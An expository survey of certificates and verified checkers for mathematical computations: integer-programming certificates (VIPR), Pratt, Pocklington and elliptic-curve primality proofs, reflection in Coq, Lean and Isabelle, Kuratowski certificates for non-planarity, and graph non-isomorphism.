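*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) introduced VIPR, a certificate format for problems in which some or all unknowns must be integers. A VIPR certificate is a list of inequalities, each with a reason. An inequality may be a linear combination of earlier ones, the result of rounding one of them, or an assumption that opens a case. A further rule, unsplitting, closes a pair of cases. If the same conclusion follows from both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1, it holds for every integer x, so the conclusion no longer depends on either assumption.

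Cheung and colleagues demonstrate the format on

2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1, 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≤ 2, −x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 3.

Suppose x₁ ≤ 0. Then the first inequality fails if x₂ ≤ 0, and the last fails if x₂ ≥ 1. Now suppose x₁ ≥ 1. The middle inequality gives x₂ ≥ 1/4, which rounds up to x₂ ≥ 1, and a linear combination then yields 0 ≥ 1. The argument takes eleven lines in VIPR, four of which are assumptions.

Each line is easy to check, but there may be very many. With k successive case distinctions, there can be 2ᵏ cases, each with its own multipliers. Cheung and colleagues note that integer problems may not have certificates of polynomial size, whereas an infeasible linear system in n variables never needs more than n + 1 nonzero multipliers.

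Tests of the format covered 107 problems, with a one-hour time limit and a 10-gigabyte limit on certificate size. Seventeen problems reached the size limit. On the 39 easier problems that the solver finished both with and without certificates, it averaged 48 seconds with them and 23 without. Writing the certificates accounts for only part of the difference, because the certifying version could use fewer of the solver's methods. Checking took 11.5 seconds on average. The average certificate took up 77 megabytes, or 34 after a program removed unnecessary lines. In one extreme case, this program reduced a certificate from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes, because the solver had proved the bound at the start and spent the rest of its search looking for a solution that reached it.

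Later work addresses the assumptions behind the check. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) applies VIPR to an open question about families of sets and warns that the check covers only the problem written in the certificate file, which may differ from the intended one because of a programming error. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) formally defines a valid VIPR certificate, which is needed to prove a checker sound.

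### The part language models play

Published work in which a language model writes the multipliers is hard to find. Ordinary solvers find them quickly, so there is little need for a model to do it. A model can be more useful for choosing which inequalities to combine. To prove 2ab ≤ a² + b² in Lean, for example, it can suggest the fact (a − b)² ≥ 0 and let `nlinarith`, a variant of `linarith` that also tries products of hypotheses, find the multipliers.

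Farkas multipliers can also help to grade optimisation problems formulated by language models, as in *ModelEquivBench* (2026). To test whether every solution of one formulation also satisfies another, the benchmark searches for exact multipliers that derive each inequality of the second from those of the first. A point that satisfies the first formulation but violates the second is a counterexample.

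The largest recent use is in pure mathematics. Johnston (2026), in *The Laplacian $S_{n,n}$ conjecture is true*, proved that no graph with n ≥ 2 nodes has a Laplacian matrix whose eigenvalues are exactly 0, 1, …, n − 1. The Laplacian has each node's number of neighbours on its diagonal and −1 for each edge. Earlier results left six values of n below 32 open, the largest of them 28.

For these six values of n, Johnston listed every possible sequence of node degrees and, for each one, built a linear system that a graph with those degrees and eigenvalues would have to satisfy. Numerical software found multipliers showing that the systems have no solution, and a program checked the multipliers in exact integer arithmetic. For a given n, the systems differ only in their right-hand sides, so one certificate can refute many of them. For n = 28, 5,204 certificates cover almost 1.5 billion degree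 sequences, an average of about 287,000 each, and checking them took 15.8 hours on a desktop computer. The six values together needed 9,904 certificates.

Readers have to trust more than these simple tests. The step from graphs to linear systems relies on a conventional written proof, and the program must not skip any degree sequence. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the original version of the code. Johnston states that he verified all the computations, and he has published the certificates so that others can test them with their own checker.

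For n = 12, where other work had already settled the conjecture, Johnston gives a degree sequence that no multipliers can rule out, because its linear system has a solution even though no such graph exists. A finite collection of these certificates also could not cover every n from 32 upwards, so for those he needed a longer mathematical argument, which ends in a different kind of certificate showing that certain polynomials are always positive.

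## Prime numbers: Pratt certificates and their successors

To prove that a number is composite, one can write down two factors and multiply them. Frank Cole did this for 2⁶⁷ − 1 at a 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society, working out 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 without a word. Finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Proving that a number is prime takes a different kind of evidence because it means ruling out every possible factorization, just as proving a linear system infeasible means ruling out every possible solution. Pratt's *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (1975) retells Cole's story and shows that primes have short certificates too.

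### A certificate for 71

Pratt's certificates use arithmetic modulo p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. The order of a number a modulo p is the smallest k > 0 for which aᵏ = 1. If some a has order p − 1, then p is prime. The powers a, a², …, aᵖ⁻¹ are all different, so they include every remainder from 1 to p − 1. None of them shares a factor with p, because multiplying it by some power of a gives 1. So no number between 1 and p divides p. Conversely, every prime p has some a of order p − 1, so this form of certificate is complete.

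The checker doesn't need to compute all p − 1 powers. A certificate for 71 consists of the base 7 and the factorisation 70 = 2 · 5 · 7, and the checker confirms that, modulo 71,

- 7⁷⁰ = 1,
- 7³⁵ = 70, 7¹⁴ = 54 and 7¹⁰ = 45, none of which is 1.

Since 7⁷⁰ = 1 modulo 71, the order of 7 divides 70. Every smaller divisor of 70 divides 35, 14 or 10, so if the order were less than 70, at least one of 7³⁵, 7¹⁴ and 7¹⁰ would equal 1, and none does. The order is therefore 70, and 71 is prime.

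This argument assumes that 2, 5 and 7 are prime. The checker accepts 2 without evidence, but the certificate must also contain certificates for 5 and 7, and for the primes those certificates use in turn.

| Prime p | Base | p − 1 | Power that must be 1 | Powers that must not be 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 7 | 2 · 5 · 7 | 7⁷⁰ = 1 | 7³⁵ = 70, 7¹⁴ = 54, 7¹⁰ = 45 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 · 3 | 3⁶ = 1 | 3³ = 6, 3² = 2 |
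| 5 | 2 | 2 · 2 | 2⁴ = 1 | 2² = 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2² = 1 | 2¹ = 2 |

A checker that assumed the listed factors of n − 1 were prime, without checking them, would be unsound. For example, it would accept 15 as prime if a certificate with base 4 listed 14 as a prime. The certificate would pass both remaining tests, because modulo 15, 4¹⁴ = 1 and 4¹ is not 1.

### How long the certificate is and how long it takes to check

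A certificate for p contains fewer than log₂ p odd primes, counting p itself and every repetition. The bound holds for p = 3, whose certificate contains one odd prime, because log₂ 3 is about 1.58. For a larger p, assume the bound holds for all smaller odd primes. Since p − 1 is even, its odd prime factors multiply to at most (p − 1)/2. Their certificates together contain at most log₂((p − 1)/2) = log₂(p − 1) − 1 odd primes, and adding p itself gives at most log₂(p − 1). Each prime comes with a base and a list of factors, which take at most a few times log₂ p bits, so the whole certificate's size is at most proportional to (log₂ p)². For a prime of 1,000 digits, log₂ p is about 3,320.

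Pratt counts every step of the argument as a line and proves that a prime p needs at most 4 log₂ p lines, rounded up. Some primes need far fewer. He constructed the prime 474,397,531, which is 2 · 3 · 5 · 251³ + 1, to have a 23-line proof, compared with its limit of 116 lines.

To compute 7⁷⁰ modulo 71, the checker squares repeatedly and reduces each result modulo 71. This takes 8 multiplications, whereas multiplying by 7 each time takes 69. In general, computing a power modulo p takes at most 2 log₂ p multiplications. Pratt shows that checking a certificate requires computing at most 3 log₂ p powers, so 6(log₂ p)² multiplications are enough, plus 2 log₂ p to multiply the factors together. With fast multiplication, the checking time grows only slightly faster than the cube of the number of digits.

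When Pratt published his result, nobody knew an efficient way to test whether a number is prime. The result put this problem in both NP and coNP, and it was the first problem in both classes with no known efficient algorithm. The only other example he could name was deciding whether a given solution of a linear program is optimal, where multipliers can certify its optimality.

### Factoring p − 1

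A suitable base is usually easy to find by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on. Factoring p − 1 is the difficult part, since nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers in general. In 2006, Grégoire, Théry and Werner reported in *A computational approach to Pocklington certificates in type theory* that factors of more than 35 digits were hard to find in practice.

A theorem that goes back to Henry Pocklington in 1914 requires only part of the factorisation. Suppose that F divides n − 1, that F > √n, and that the certificate lists the primes q that divide F. Then n is prime if some base a satisfies two conditions:

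- aⁿ⁻¹ = 1 modulo n;
- for each q, the number a^((n−1)/q) − 1 has no factor in common with n.

To see why, let r be any prime factor of n. Modulo r, the order of a divides n − 1 but does not divide (n − 1)/q for any q, so it must be a multiple of F. The order also divides r − 1 because r is prime, so r is larger than F and therefore larger than √n. A composite n would have a prime factor no larger than √n, so n is prime.

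For 71 we can take F = 10, since √71 is about 8.4. With base 7, the two numbers to test are 7³⁵ − 1 ≡ 69 and 7¹⁴ − 1 ≡ 53 (mod 71), and neither shares a factor greater than 1 with 71. The certificate no longer has to cover the factor 7 of 70.

Grégoire and colleagues used a stronger version of Pocklington's condition, by Brillhart, Lehmer and Selfridge, in which F only has to reach about the cube root of n. In that case n has at most two prime factors. If it had two, a certain quadratic equation would have whole-number solutions. The checker rules this out by testing that the equation's discriminant is not a perfect square. *PrimeCert*, a library for primality proofs in Lean, includes an example with a 60-digit prime n. The certificate factors a 24-digit divisor of n − 1, which is too small for Pocklington's condition but large enough for the cube-root version, and does not factor the remaining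 37-digit part.

Grégoire and colleagues wrote a program that found certificates for most primes n below 100 digits. For larger primes, they called success a question of luck, because n − 1 must happen to have many small factors. They had more success with Mersenne primes, which have the form 2ᵏ − 1, because algebraic identities split n − 1 into smaller pieces. But for 2³²¹⁷ − 1, which has 969 digits, the program could not certify one 90-digit prime factor of n − 1, so they had to find other factors to use instead. For the next Mersenne prime, 2⁴²⁵³ − 1, they could not factor enough of n − 1.

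### Elliptic curves

Neither Pratt's nor Pocklington's method helps if p − 1 is hard to factor. Elliptic curves give the prover many other numbers to try to factor. An elliptic curve modulo N is the set of solutions to an equation y² = x³ + ax + b modulo N, together with an extra point written ∞. Points can be added using a rule in which ∞ acts as zero, and kP stands for the sum of k copies of P. If N is prime, the number of points lies within 2√N of N + 1 and varies with a and b. The prover can therefore try different curves until it finds one whose number of points is a few small factors times a large prime.

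Asuncion (2018), in *ECPP in PARI/GP*, states the criterion that a certificate uses. An integer N > 6 is prime if there are a curve, a point P on it and a number m = qs such that

q is prime, q > (N^(1/4) + 1)², mP = ∞ and sP ≠ ∞.

He illustrates it with N = 97, the curve y² = x³ + 69x + 2, the point P = (12, 91) and m = 93 = 31 · 3. Here q = 31 exceeds the bound of about 17.1, 93P = ∞, and 3P = (23, 46).

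The argument resembles Pocklington's. If N were composite, it would have a prime factor r no larger than √N. Modulo r, the curve would have at most (√r + 1)² points, which is no more than (N^(1/4) + 1)². But the smallest positive k with kP = ∞ modulo r would be a multiple of q, and k cannot exceed the number of points, so the curve would have at least q points. This is a contradiction, because q is larger than (N^(1/4) + 1)². The argument requires sP to differ from ∞ modulo every prime factor of N, which the checker can establish by computing a gcd.

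The certificate must then prove that q is prime, using another curve, and so on down to a small prime. In practice each q is only a little smaller than the number before it, so the chain for a large prime has thousands of steps. Enge (2024), in *FastECPP over MPI*, gives the running times and certificate size for an L-bit number, ignoring logarithmic factors. Finding the certificate takes time proportional to L⁴, though this estimate relies on unproved assumptions. The certificate has about L² bits, and checking it takes time proportional to L³. For the first prime after 10¹⁰⁰⁰, PARI/GP took 18 seconds on a machine with 128 cores. For the first prime after 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, it took nearly 14 hours, and Enge's software took under 4 hours.

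The largest elliptic-curve proofs concern repunits, numbers whose digits are all 1. Enge, in *Primality record with ECPP*, describes two of them:

| Digits | Steps in the certificate | Processor time to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 86,453 | about 2,980 | 408 years |
| 109,297 | 6,847 | 220 years |

Checking the smaller one took 190 processor-days, or about two days on 96 cores. Finding the certificate took almost 800 times as much processor time. The larger record took Enge and Paul Underwood about two years. It was still first on the list in The Prime Pages' *Elliptic Curve Primality Proof* in November 2026. Enge estimates that the next candidate, a repunit of 270,343 digits, would take 66 years at the same rate.

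The larger number took less processor time partly because Underwood used a faster arithmetic library, whose floating-point calculations can produce errors. Enge points out that these errors cannot affect the result, since a different program checks the finished certificate. The new certificate has more than twice as many steps because Underwood ran the first phase on 64 cores, while Enge had used between 759 and 2,639. With more cores, the software can compare several curves at each step and keep the one that shrinks the number most. This takes more processor time in total but produces a shorter certificate, which is faster to check.

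### Reflection: running the checker inside Coq

Anyone who checks these certificates with an ordinary program has to trust that program's code. Grégoire and colleagues wrote their checker in Coq (now called Rocq) and used Coq to prove it sound.

A traditional formal proof would justify every multiplication by rules of arithmetic, which makes it enormous for large numbers. Coq's conversion rule offers an alternative. Under this rule, two statements that evaluate to the same thing have the same proofs. Since 2 + 2 evaluates to 4, a proof of 4 = 4 is also a proof of 2 + 2 = 4. The kernel does the addition when it checks the proof, so the proof doesn't include those steps.

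The checker is a function C that takes a list l of Pocklington certificates and returns true or false. Grégoire and colleagues proved a general theorem about it:

if C(l) = true, then every number that l certifies is prime.

To prove that a particular number is prime, one applies this theorem to its certificate and supplies the trivial proof that true = true. The kernel accepts this as a proof of C(l) = true only if C(l) evaluates to true, so it has to run the checker. The resulting proof contains little besides the certificate. Grégoire and colleagues didn't prove that C is also complete.

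Before their work, the largest number anyone had proved prime in Coq was the 44-digit (2¹⁴⁸ + 1)/17, which is also the largest anyone has proved prime by hand.

| Method for (2¹⁴⁸ + 1)/17 | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step deduction | 1.2 MB | 351 seconds |
| Reflection | 0.8 KB | 338 seconds |
| Reflection with Coq's virtual machine | 0.8 KB | 2.8 seconds |

Reflection made the proof about 1,500 times smaller but hardly any faster to check. The speed came from a virtual machine that had recently been added to Coq, which translates programs into bytecode before running them. Users then have to trust the virtual machine as well. With it, Coq checked a proof for a 200-digit prime in 191 seconds and the one for 2³²¹⁷ − 1 in 26 hours.

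Coq still stored each number as a chain of single bits and did not use the processor's arithmetic, which made large calculations slow. A C program built the certificates for the first 100,000 primes in about 4 seconds, but Coq took 24 minutes to check them. Certificates can therefore take longer to check than to find when the primes are small, because the factorisation is trivial and the slow checker takes up most of the time.

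### Isabelle, Lean and fast arithmetic

Wimmer and Noschinski (2013), in *Pratt's Primality Certificates*, formalised Pratt's original system in Isabelle. They proved soundness, completeness and a bound on certificate size, and included a checker that Isabelle can run. Isabelle's kernel has no conversion rule like Coq's, which leaves two ways to run such a checker. Isabelle can carry out the calculation as a series of small logical steps that each pass through the kernel, which is slow but adds nothing to the trusted base. It can also translate the checker into an ordinary programming language and execute it, which is much faster but requires trust in the translation and the compiler.

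Mathlib contains a theorem that corresponds to a single row of Pratt's table:

```
theorem lucas_primality (p : ℕ) (a : ZMod p)
    (ha : a ^ (p - 1) = 1)
    (hd : ∀ q : ℕ, q.Prime → q ∣ p - 1 →
      a ^ ((p - 1) / q) ≠ 1) : p.Prime
```

`ZMod p` is Lean's name for the numbers modulo p. The theorem is named after Édouard Lucas's test, on which Pratt based his certificates. It is the witness property for one step, and applying it to 71 requires a proof that 2, 5 and 7 are the only prime divisors of 70. The theorem adds nothing to the trusted base.

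The powers still have to be computed, and the official Lean kernel does this with GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large integers. An error in GMP's multiplication could lead the kernel to accept a composite number as prime. Checking the proof with a second kernel that uses a different arithmetic library would guard against such an error. The trusted base is larger than the one Coq needed for its chains of bits, but the arithmetic is much faster. *PrimeCert* does not rely on Lean's compiler, which an alternative command, `native_decide`, would add to the trusted base.

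### Tests that need no certificate

For some numbers, a direct calculation is better than a certificate. Lucas's test for Mersenne numbers starts with S₀ = 4 and repeatedly squares and subtracts 2, so S₁ = 14 and S₂ = 194. For k > 2, the number 2ᵏ − 1 is prime exactly when it divides Sₖ₋₂. For example, 7 = 2³ − 1 divides 14. Grégoire and colleagues also proved this theorem in Coq. Using it, Coq confirmed that 2³²¹⁷ − 1 is prime in about 4 hours, compared with 26 for the Pocklington certificate, and proved the primality of a 1,332-digit Mersenne number that they had been unable to certify.

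In 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a test that works for every number, known as AKS. It builds on the fact that for n > 1,

(X + 1)ⁿ = Xⁿ + 1 modulo n

holds exactly when n is prime. For n = 3, the left side is X³ + 3X² + 3X + 1, and the middle terms vanish modulo 3. For n = 4, the term 6X² leaves 2X². Expanding the power takes too long for a large n, so AKS compares only remainders after division by Xʳ − 1, for a fairly small r, and does so with X + a for a limited range of values a. The three proved that this is enough once a few simple tests have excluded perfect powers and numbers with small factors.

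AKS was the first primality test that always gives the right answer, relies on no unproved conjecture and runs in time polynomial in the number of digits. Checking the answer means running the test again. Enge estimates that the fastest known relative of AKS takes roughly L⁴ steps, similar to finding an elliptic-curve certificate and well above the L³ needed to check one. It also benefits less from parallel computing.

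Gary Miller's 1976 test is simpler. Let n − 1 = 2ˢt, with t odd. As defined in lecture notes from MIT (2019), a base a is a witness for the compositeness of n if aᵗ is not 1 modulo n and none of aᵗ, a²ᵗ, a⁴ᵗ and so on, up to the exponent 2ˢ⁻¹t, is −1 modulo n. Such a witness is evidence that n is composite, whereas Pratt's base helps to prove that a number is prime. A prime has no witnesses, because only 1 and −1 have the square 1 modulo a prime. Every odd composite number has witnesses, but not every base is one. For example, 2 is not a witness for 2047 = 23 · 89.

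Michael Rabin showed that for any odd composite n > 9, at least three quarters of the possible bases are witnesses. A checker that tries 20 random bases therefore has at most a 4⁻²⁰ chance, or about one in a trillion, of missing a composite number. The checker has to pick the bases itself, since a prover could supply only bases that are not witnesses. Even then, passing the test does not prove that a number is prime. According to *The ECPP home page*, the answer amounts to "I could not find any reason why this number should not be prime."

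### What the generalised Riemann hypothesis would change

Miller's test becomes a proof if one tries enough bases and the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. The hypothesis concerns Dirichlet characters, which are functions χ that depend only on the remainder modulo a fixed m and satisfy χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). Each character has an L-function, the sum of χ(k)/kˢ over all positive integers k, extended to complex values of s. The hypothesis is that every zero of an L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. The ordinary Riemann hypothesis is the case in which χ is always 1.

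For every odd composite n, there is a character χ that equals 1 at every non-witness but not at every number coprime to n. Any a < n with χ(a) ≠ 1 is therefore a witness. In 1990 Eric Bach proved that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, some a below 2(ln n)² has this property, so an odd n with no witness up to that limit must be prime. For 71, the limit is about 36. The ordinary Riemann hypothesis would not be enough, because it does not cover all the characters the argument uses.

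Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of November 2026, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains how the proof's five theorems express the ordinary and generalised hypotheses and reports that Lean's kernel and an independent one accepted all five. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the theorems cover every positive modulus m, and therefore every character that Miller's test needs. The joint certification by the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mentions only the ordinary hypothesis. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)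 points out that the generalised part needs separate checking.

Rubinstein does not draw the following inference about primality proofs. If somebody proved Bach's theorem in Lean and combined it with Alpöge's, the result would be a single theorem that an odd number n > 1 is prime if no base up to 2(ln n)² is a witness. By reflection, a proof for a particular n could then consist of this theorem and an instruction to run the test. It would need no factorisation, no curve and no search that might fail.

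The general argument would become much longer in return. A reader can verify the reasoning behind Pratt's certificates by hand in a few minutes, whereas Miller's test would rely on a proof of about 76,000 lines, even in the shortened version Rubinstein describes. Kernels would need to check that proof only once, however many primes people tested afterwards.

Each prime would also take longer to check with Miller's test than with a certificate. For a 200-digit number, the limit on the bases is about 424,000. Only prime bases need testing, because the smallest a with χ(a) ≠ 1 is always prime, but that still leaves nearly 36,000, each requiring a power modulo n. A Pocklington certificate for a number of that size needs far fewer powers. For large numbers, Miller's test takes roughly L⁴ steps, about the same as finding an elliptic-curve certificate. Checking an existing certificate of that kind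 takes about L³ steps and doesn't rely on the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

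## Non-planar graphs: Kuratowski subgraphs and a checker proved correct

A graph is planar if you can draw it on paper without any edges crossing. LEDA, the library of algorithms that Mehlhorn and Näher began in 1989, included a planarity test that, in early releases, declared some planar graphs non-planar. Mehlhorn and Näher had hoped to prevent such errors by making LEDA's code resemble textbook pseudo-code as closely as possible. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) reports that the project adopted certifying algorithms around 1995 and reimplemented the whole library, and that by 2010 nobody had found an error in any of its graph algorithms for several years, despite heavy use.

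The new planarity test outputs a certificate with either answer. It could still contain a bug, but the bug could no longer lead a user who checks the certificate to accept a planar graph as non-planar, because a planar graph has no Kuratowski subgraph.

### A certificate for each answer

For a planar graph, the certificate is an embedding, which lists each node's neighbours in the order in which they appear around it in a drawing. It contains no coordinates. Take four nodes, all joined to each other, with 1, 2 and 3 at the corners of a triangle and 4 in the middle. Counterclockwise, the lists are

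- node 1: 2, 4, 3
- node 2: 3, 4, 1
- node 3: 1, 4, 2
- node 4: 1, 2, 3.

The checker uses these lists to trace the faces, the regions into which the drawing divides the plane. It walks along an edge from u to v, then continues to the neighbour after u in v's list, or to the first neighbour if u is last. After walking from 1 to 2, it continues to 3 and then back to 1. Once it has walked along every edge in both directions, it has found four faces: 1-2-3, 1-4-2, 2-4-3 and 3-4-1.

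A connected graph drawn in the plane without crossings satisfies Euler's formula, n − m + f = 2, where n, m and f are the numbers of nodes, edges and faces. Here 4 − 6 + 4 = 2, so the checker accepts. If someone swaps 2 and 3 in the list for node 4, the walks produce only two faces. Then 4 − 6 + 2 = 0, so the checker rejects the lists, which describe a drawing on the surface of a doughnut.

The certificate for a non-planar graph is a Kuratowski subgraph, which is a part of the graph that is a subdivision of K₅ or K₃,₃. K₅ has five nodes, all joined to each other. K₃,₃ has two groups of three nodes, with each node joined to all three in the other group. A subdivision of a graph is made by placing zero or more new nodes along its edges. Kuratowski's theorem says that a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn in the plane without edges crossing, exactly when it has no Kuratowski subgraph.

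Both certificates can be found in time proportional to the size of the graph. Mehlhorn's slides credit Chiba and colleagues with a linear-time algorithm for embeddings in 1985, and Hundack, Mehlhorn and Näher with one for Kuratowski subgraphs in 1997. Neither certificate needs to be much larger than the graph.

### The Petersen graph

The Petersen graph has ten nodes and fifteen edges. Nodes 0 to 4 form an outer cycle 0-1-2-3-4, each outer node i has an edge to node i + 5, and the inner nodes form the cycle 5-7-9-6-8. The usual drawing, a star inside a pentagon, has five crossings, but that doesn't rule out a drawing with none.

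To get a certificate, delete node 0 and its three edges. The remaining nine nodes and twelve edges are a subdivision of K₃,₃ with the groups {2, 8, 9} and {3, 6, 7}:

| | 3 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 2-3 | 2-1-6 | 2-7 |
| **8** | 8-3 | 8-6 | 8-5-7 |
| **9** | 9-4-3 | 9-6 | 9-7 |

Six of the nine links are single edges, and the other three pass through nodes 1, 5 and 4.

*Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl* (Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn, 2014) describes a four-step checker that receives only the graph and the nodes and edges of the certificate, without the table.

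1. It tests that the certificate is part of the graph. All twelve edges are among the fifteen edges of the Petersen graph.
2. It tests that no edge joins a node to itself.
3. It contracts the certificate. Nodes 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9 have three edges each, so the checker keeps them. From each of these nodes it follows every edge until it reaches another of them, and records the two as joined. Starting from 2 towards 1, for example, it arrives at 6.
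4. It tests whether the result is K₅ or K₃,₃. Here it finds the nine links in the table, which make up K₃,₃.

The checker rejects a certificate in the third step if more than six of its nodes have three or more edges. All ten nodes of the Petersen graph have three edges, so the checker would reject the whole graph as a certificate that it is non-planar. The prover has to find which part of the graph to leave out.

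A different format might list the nine paths explicitly, but the checker would then have to test that the paths meet only at their ends. Without that test, it could wrongly accept a star, in which a central node c has an edge to each of six others. If the six are split into two groups of three, a path through c joins every node in the first group to every node in the second, yet a star is planar. With contraction, the checker doesn't need a separate test to reject the star. Node c has six edges and the outer nodes have one each, so the checker keeps only c and rejects.

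Contraction also discards loose ends and detached cycles, so the checker accepts some certificates that are not exact subdivisions. Noschinski and colleagues proved that this is harmless, because any certificate that contracts to K₅ or K₃,₃ contains a subdivision of that graph. They also proved that the checker accepts every exact subdivision.

Their C code is slower than it could be. To take one step along a path it may search the entire list of edges, so its running time can grow with the square of the certificate's size.

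### Only the easy half matters for soundness

To trust an accepted certificate, one needs to know that a graph containing a subdivision of K₅ or K₃,₃ cannot be planar. This follows from Euler's formula. K₅ has 5 nodes and 10 edges, so a drawing without crossings would have 2 − 5 + 10 = 7 faces. Each face would have at least three sides, for a total of at least 21, but 10 edges have only 20 sides. K₃,₃ has 6 nodes and 9 edges, so it would have 5 faces. It contains no triangles, so each face would have at least four sides, for a total of at least 20, but 9 edges have only 18.

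A subdivision of K₅ or K₃,₃ can't be drawn without crossings, because erasing the extra nodes from such a drawing would leave a drawing of K₅ or K₃,₃ without crossings, which is impossible. Any graph that contains such a subdivision is also non-planar, because a drawing of the whole graph includes a drawing of the subdivision.

The converse, that every non-planar graph has a Kuratowski subgraph, is much harder to prove, and nothing above relies on it. If it were false, some non-planar graphs would have no certificate, but the checker would still never accept a planar graph. Farkas' lemma also has an easy direction, which shows that a certificate proves a system of linear inequalities infeasible, and a harder one, which shows that every infeasible system has a certificate.

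One could also use the counting argument directly as a certificate. The shortest cycle in the Petersen graph has five edges, so the 2 − 10 + 15 = 7 faces of a planar drawing would need at least 35 sides, but the 15 edges provide only 30. The same argument fails for K₃,₃ with one extra node placed on an edge. This graph is non-planar and has 7 nodes, 10 edges and a shortest cycle of length four, so its 5 faces would need at least 20 sides. Its edges provide exactly 20, so there is no contradiction. Counting is therefore sound but incomplete, whereas the hard half of Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every non-planar graph contains a Kuratowski subgraph.

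### Proving the checkers correct

Around 2000, Mehlhorn and Harald Ganzinger tried to verify LEDA's checkers formally and failed. The first success came in 2011. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, extended the 2011 work to three checkers, for connectivity, shortest paths and matchings. For each they proved that

- on any well-formed input the checker halts, and it accepts exactly when the certificate passes the intended test W;
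- the witness property holds, so an accepted answer is correct.

They deliberately left out a proof that every correct answer has a certificate, which soundness does not require.

They proved the statement about the code with VCC, a tool that checks annotated C programs automatically, and the witness property with Isabelle. They connected the two with a translation by hand. This division did not suit non-planarity, because even proving the contraction code correct requires graph theory, which they would have had to formalise in both systems. Noschinski and colleagues therefore did everything in Isabelle. They first verified the checker in Simpl, a programming language defined inside Isabelle, and then verified a C version, which a parser and the tool AutoCorres translated into Isabelle.

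| Checker | Lines of C | Lines of annotation and proof |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 61 | 427 |
| Shortest paths | 107 | 795 |
| Matching | 124 | 745 |
| Non-planarity | about 300 | 3,200 |

The figures for the first three checkers omit the definitions carried over from VCC to Isabelle. The non-planarity checker required another 1,400 lines for a framework that later projects can reuse. None of the figures includes the Isabelle graph theory library that the proofs build on.

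The Simpl version of the non-planarity checker took only 1,300 lines. Much of the additional work for the C version came from C's integers, which have a largest possible value. This surprised Noschinski and colleagues, because the program only compares numbers and adds 1 to them.

Mehlhorn recalls that each of LEDA's advanced algorithms took several person-months to implement, and verifying a checker took less time. He and his colleagues also briefly tried to verify the matching program itself, but gave up after estimating that it would take several person-years. By 2019, Abdulaziz had largely finished verifying the underlying algorithm in Isabelle.

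The work on the checkers uncovered two flaws. The matching checker did not test whether M was a matching or whether its edges belonged to the graph. The connectivity checker used a tree giving every node's distance from a root as its certificate, but stored these distances in a type of integer that usually goes up to 65,535. In a path of 200,000 nodes, some node is at least 100,000 steps from the root, whichever node is the root, so the checker could not read any certificate that this graph is connected.

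VCC had accepted the connectivity checker even though a flaw made it incomplete. Alkassar and colleagues had not set out to prove completeness, that is, that certificates exist. Noschinski and colleagues noticed the flaw when they repeated the verification with AutoCorres and had to prove by hand that an addition could not overflow.

### What the user still has to trust

Using a verified checker means trusting more than Isabelle's kernel, although Mehlhorn claims in his slides that the kernel is enough. Noschinski and colleagues also rely on the parser that translates C into Isabelle, though they regard it as much simpler than VCC. The C compiler and the hardware have to work too. The proofs also don't cover the programs in LEDA, which are written in C++. As Abdulaziz and colleagues point out, they cover translations made by hand.

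The proof for the non-planarity checker also assumes that the graph and the certificate are well-formed, meaning that every edge joins two nodes on the list of nodes. This assumption matters more if a learned prover writes the certificate, since a malformed file might cause the checker to accept a planar graph. Another program has to read the file and reject malformed data, and the user has to trust that program too.

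Noschinski and colleagues define a planar graph as one that has no Kuratowski subgraph, so their theorem is not about drawings. To conclude that a graph cannot be drawn in the plane without crossings, a reader has to add the argument from Euler's formula on paper. This is again only the easy half of Kuratowski's theorem, but Isabelle has not checked it.

A larger Isabelle development, Noschinski's *Graph Theory* (2026), removes most of this gap. It defines planarity through ordered lists of neighbours and Euler's formula, as in the embedding certificate above, and proves that K₅ and K₃,₃ are not planar in this sense. It includes a procedure, proved correct, that decides whether a graph is planar by trying every possible set of lists. There are only 64 sets for K₃,₃ and 7,776 for K₅. It also contains verified checkers for both kinds of certificate. The step from ordered lists to curves on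 paper remains informal.

### Graphs that are not isomorphic

Planarity is unusually convenient because both answers have small certificates. Graph isomorphism, by contrast, is easier to certify when the answer is yes. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other, and the renaming is a short certificate. It is harder to certify that no renaming works. A cycle of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes with two neighbours each, but they are not isomorphic because only the second graph contains a triangle. For other pairs, there may be no such obvious difference.

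*A Proof System for Graph (Non)-Isomorphism Verification* (Banković, Drecun and Marić, 2023) uses canonical forms to certify whether two graphs are isomorphic. A canonical form is a standard renumbering of a graph, chosen so that two graphs are isomorphic exactly when their canonical forms are identical. The method gives different colours to nodes it can distinguish. When several nodes still share a colour, it picks one such group and tries giving each member in turn a colour of its own. These choices form a tree in which each leaf is a complete numbering of the nodes. A fixed rule selects the leaf whose numbering gives the canonical form.

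The certificate has to show that no other leaf is better. It can rule out a branch because its numerical score is lower than that of another branch at the same depth, or because a symmetry of the graph maps an earlier branch onto it. A separate checker verifies these steps. Banković and colleagues proved in Isabelle that the general method is correct and that their rules for certificates are sound.

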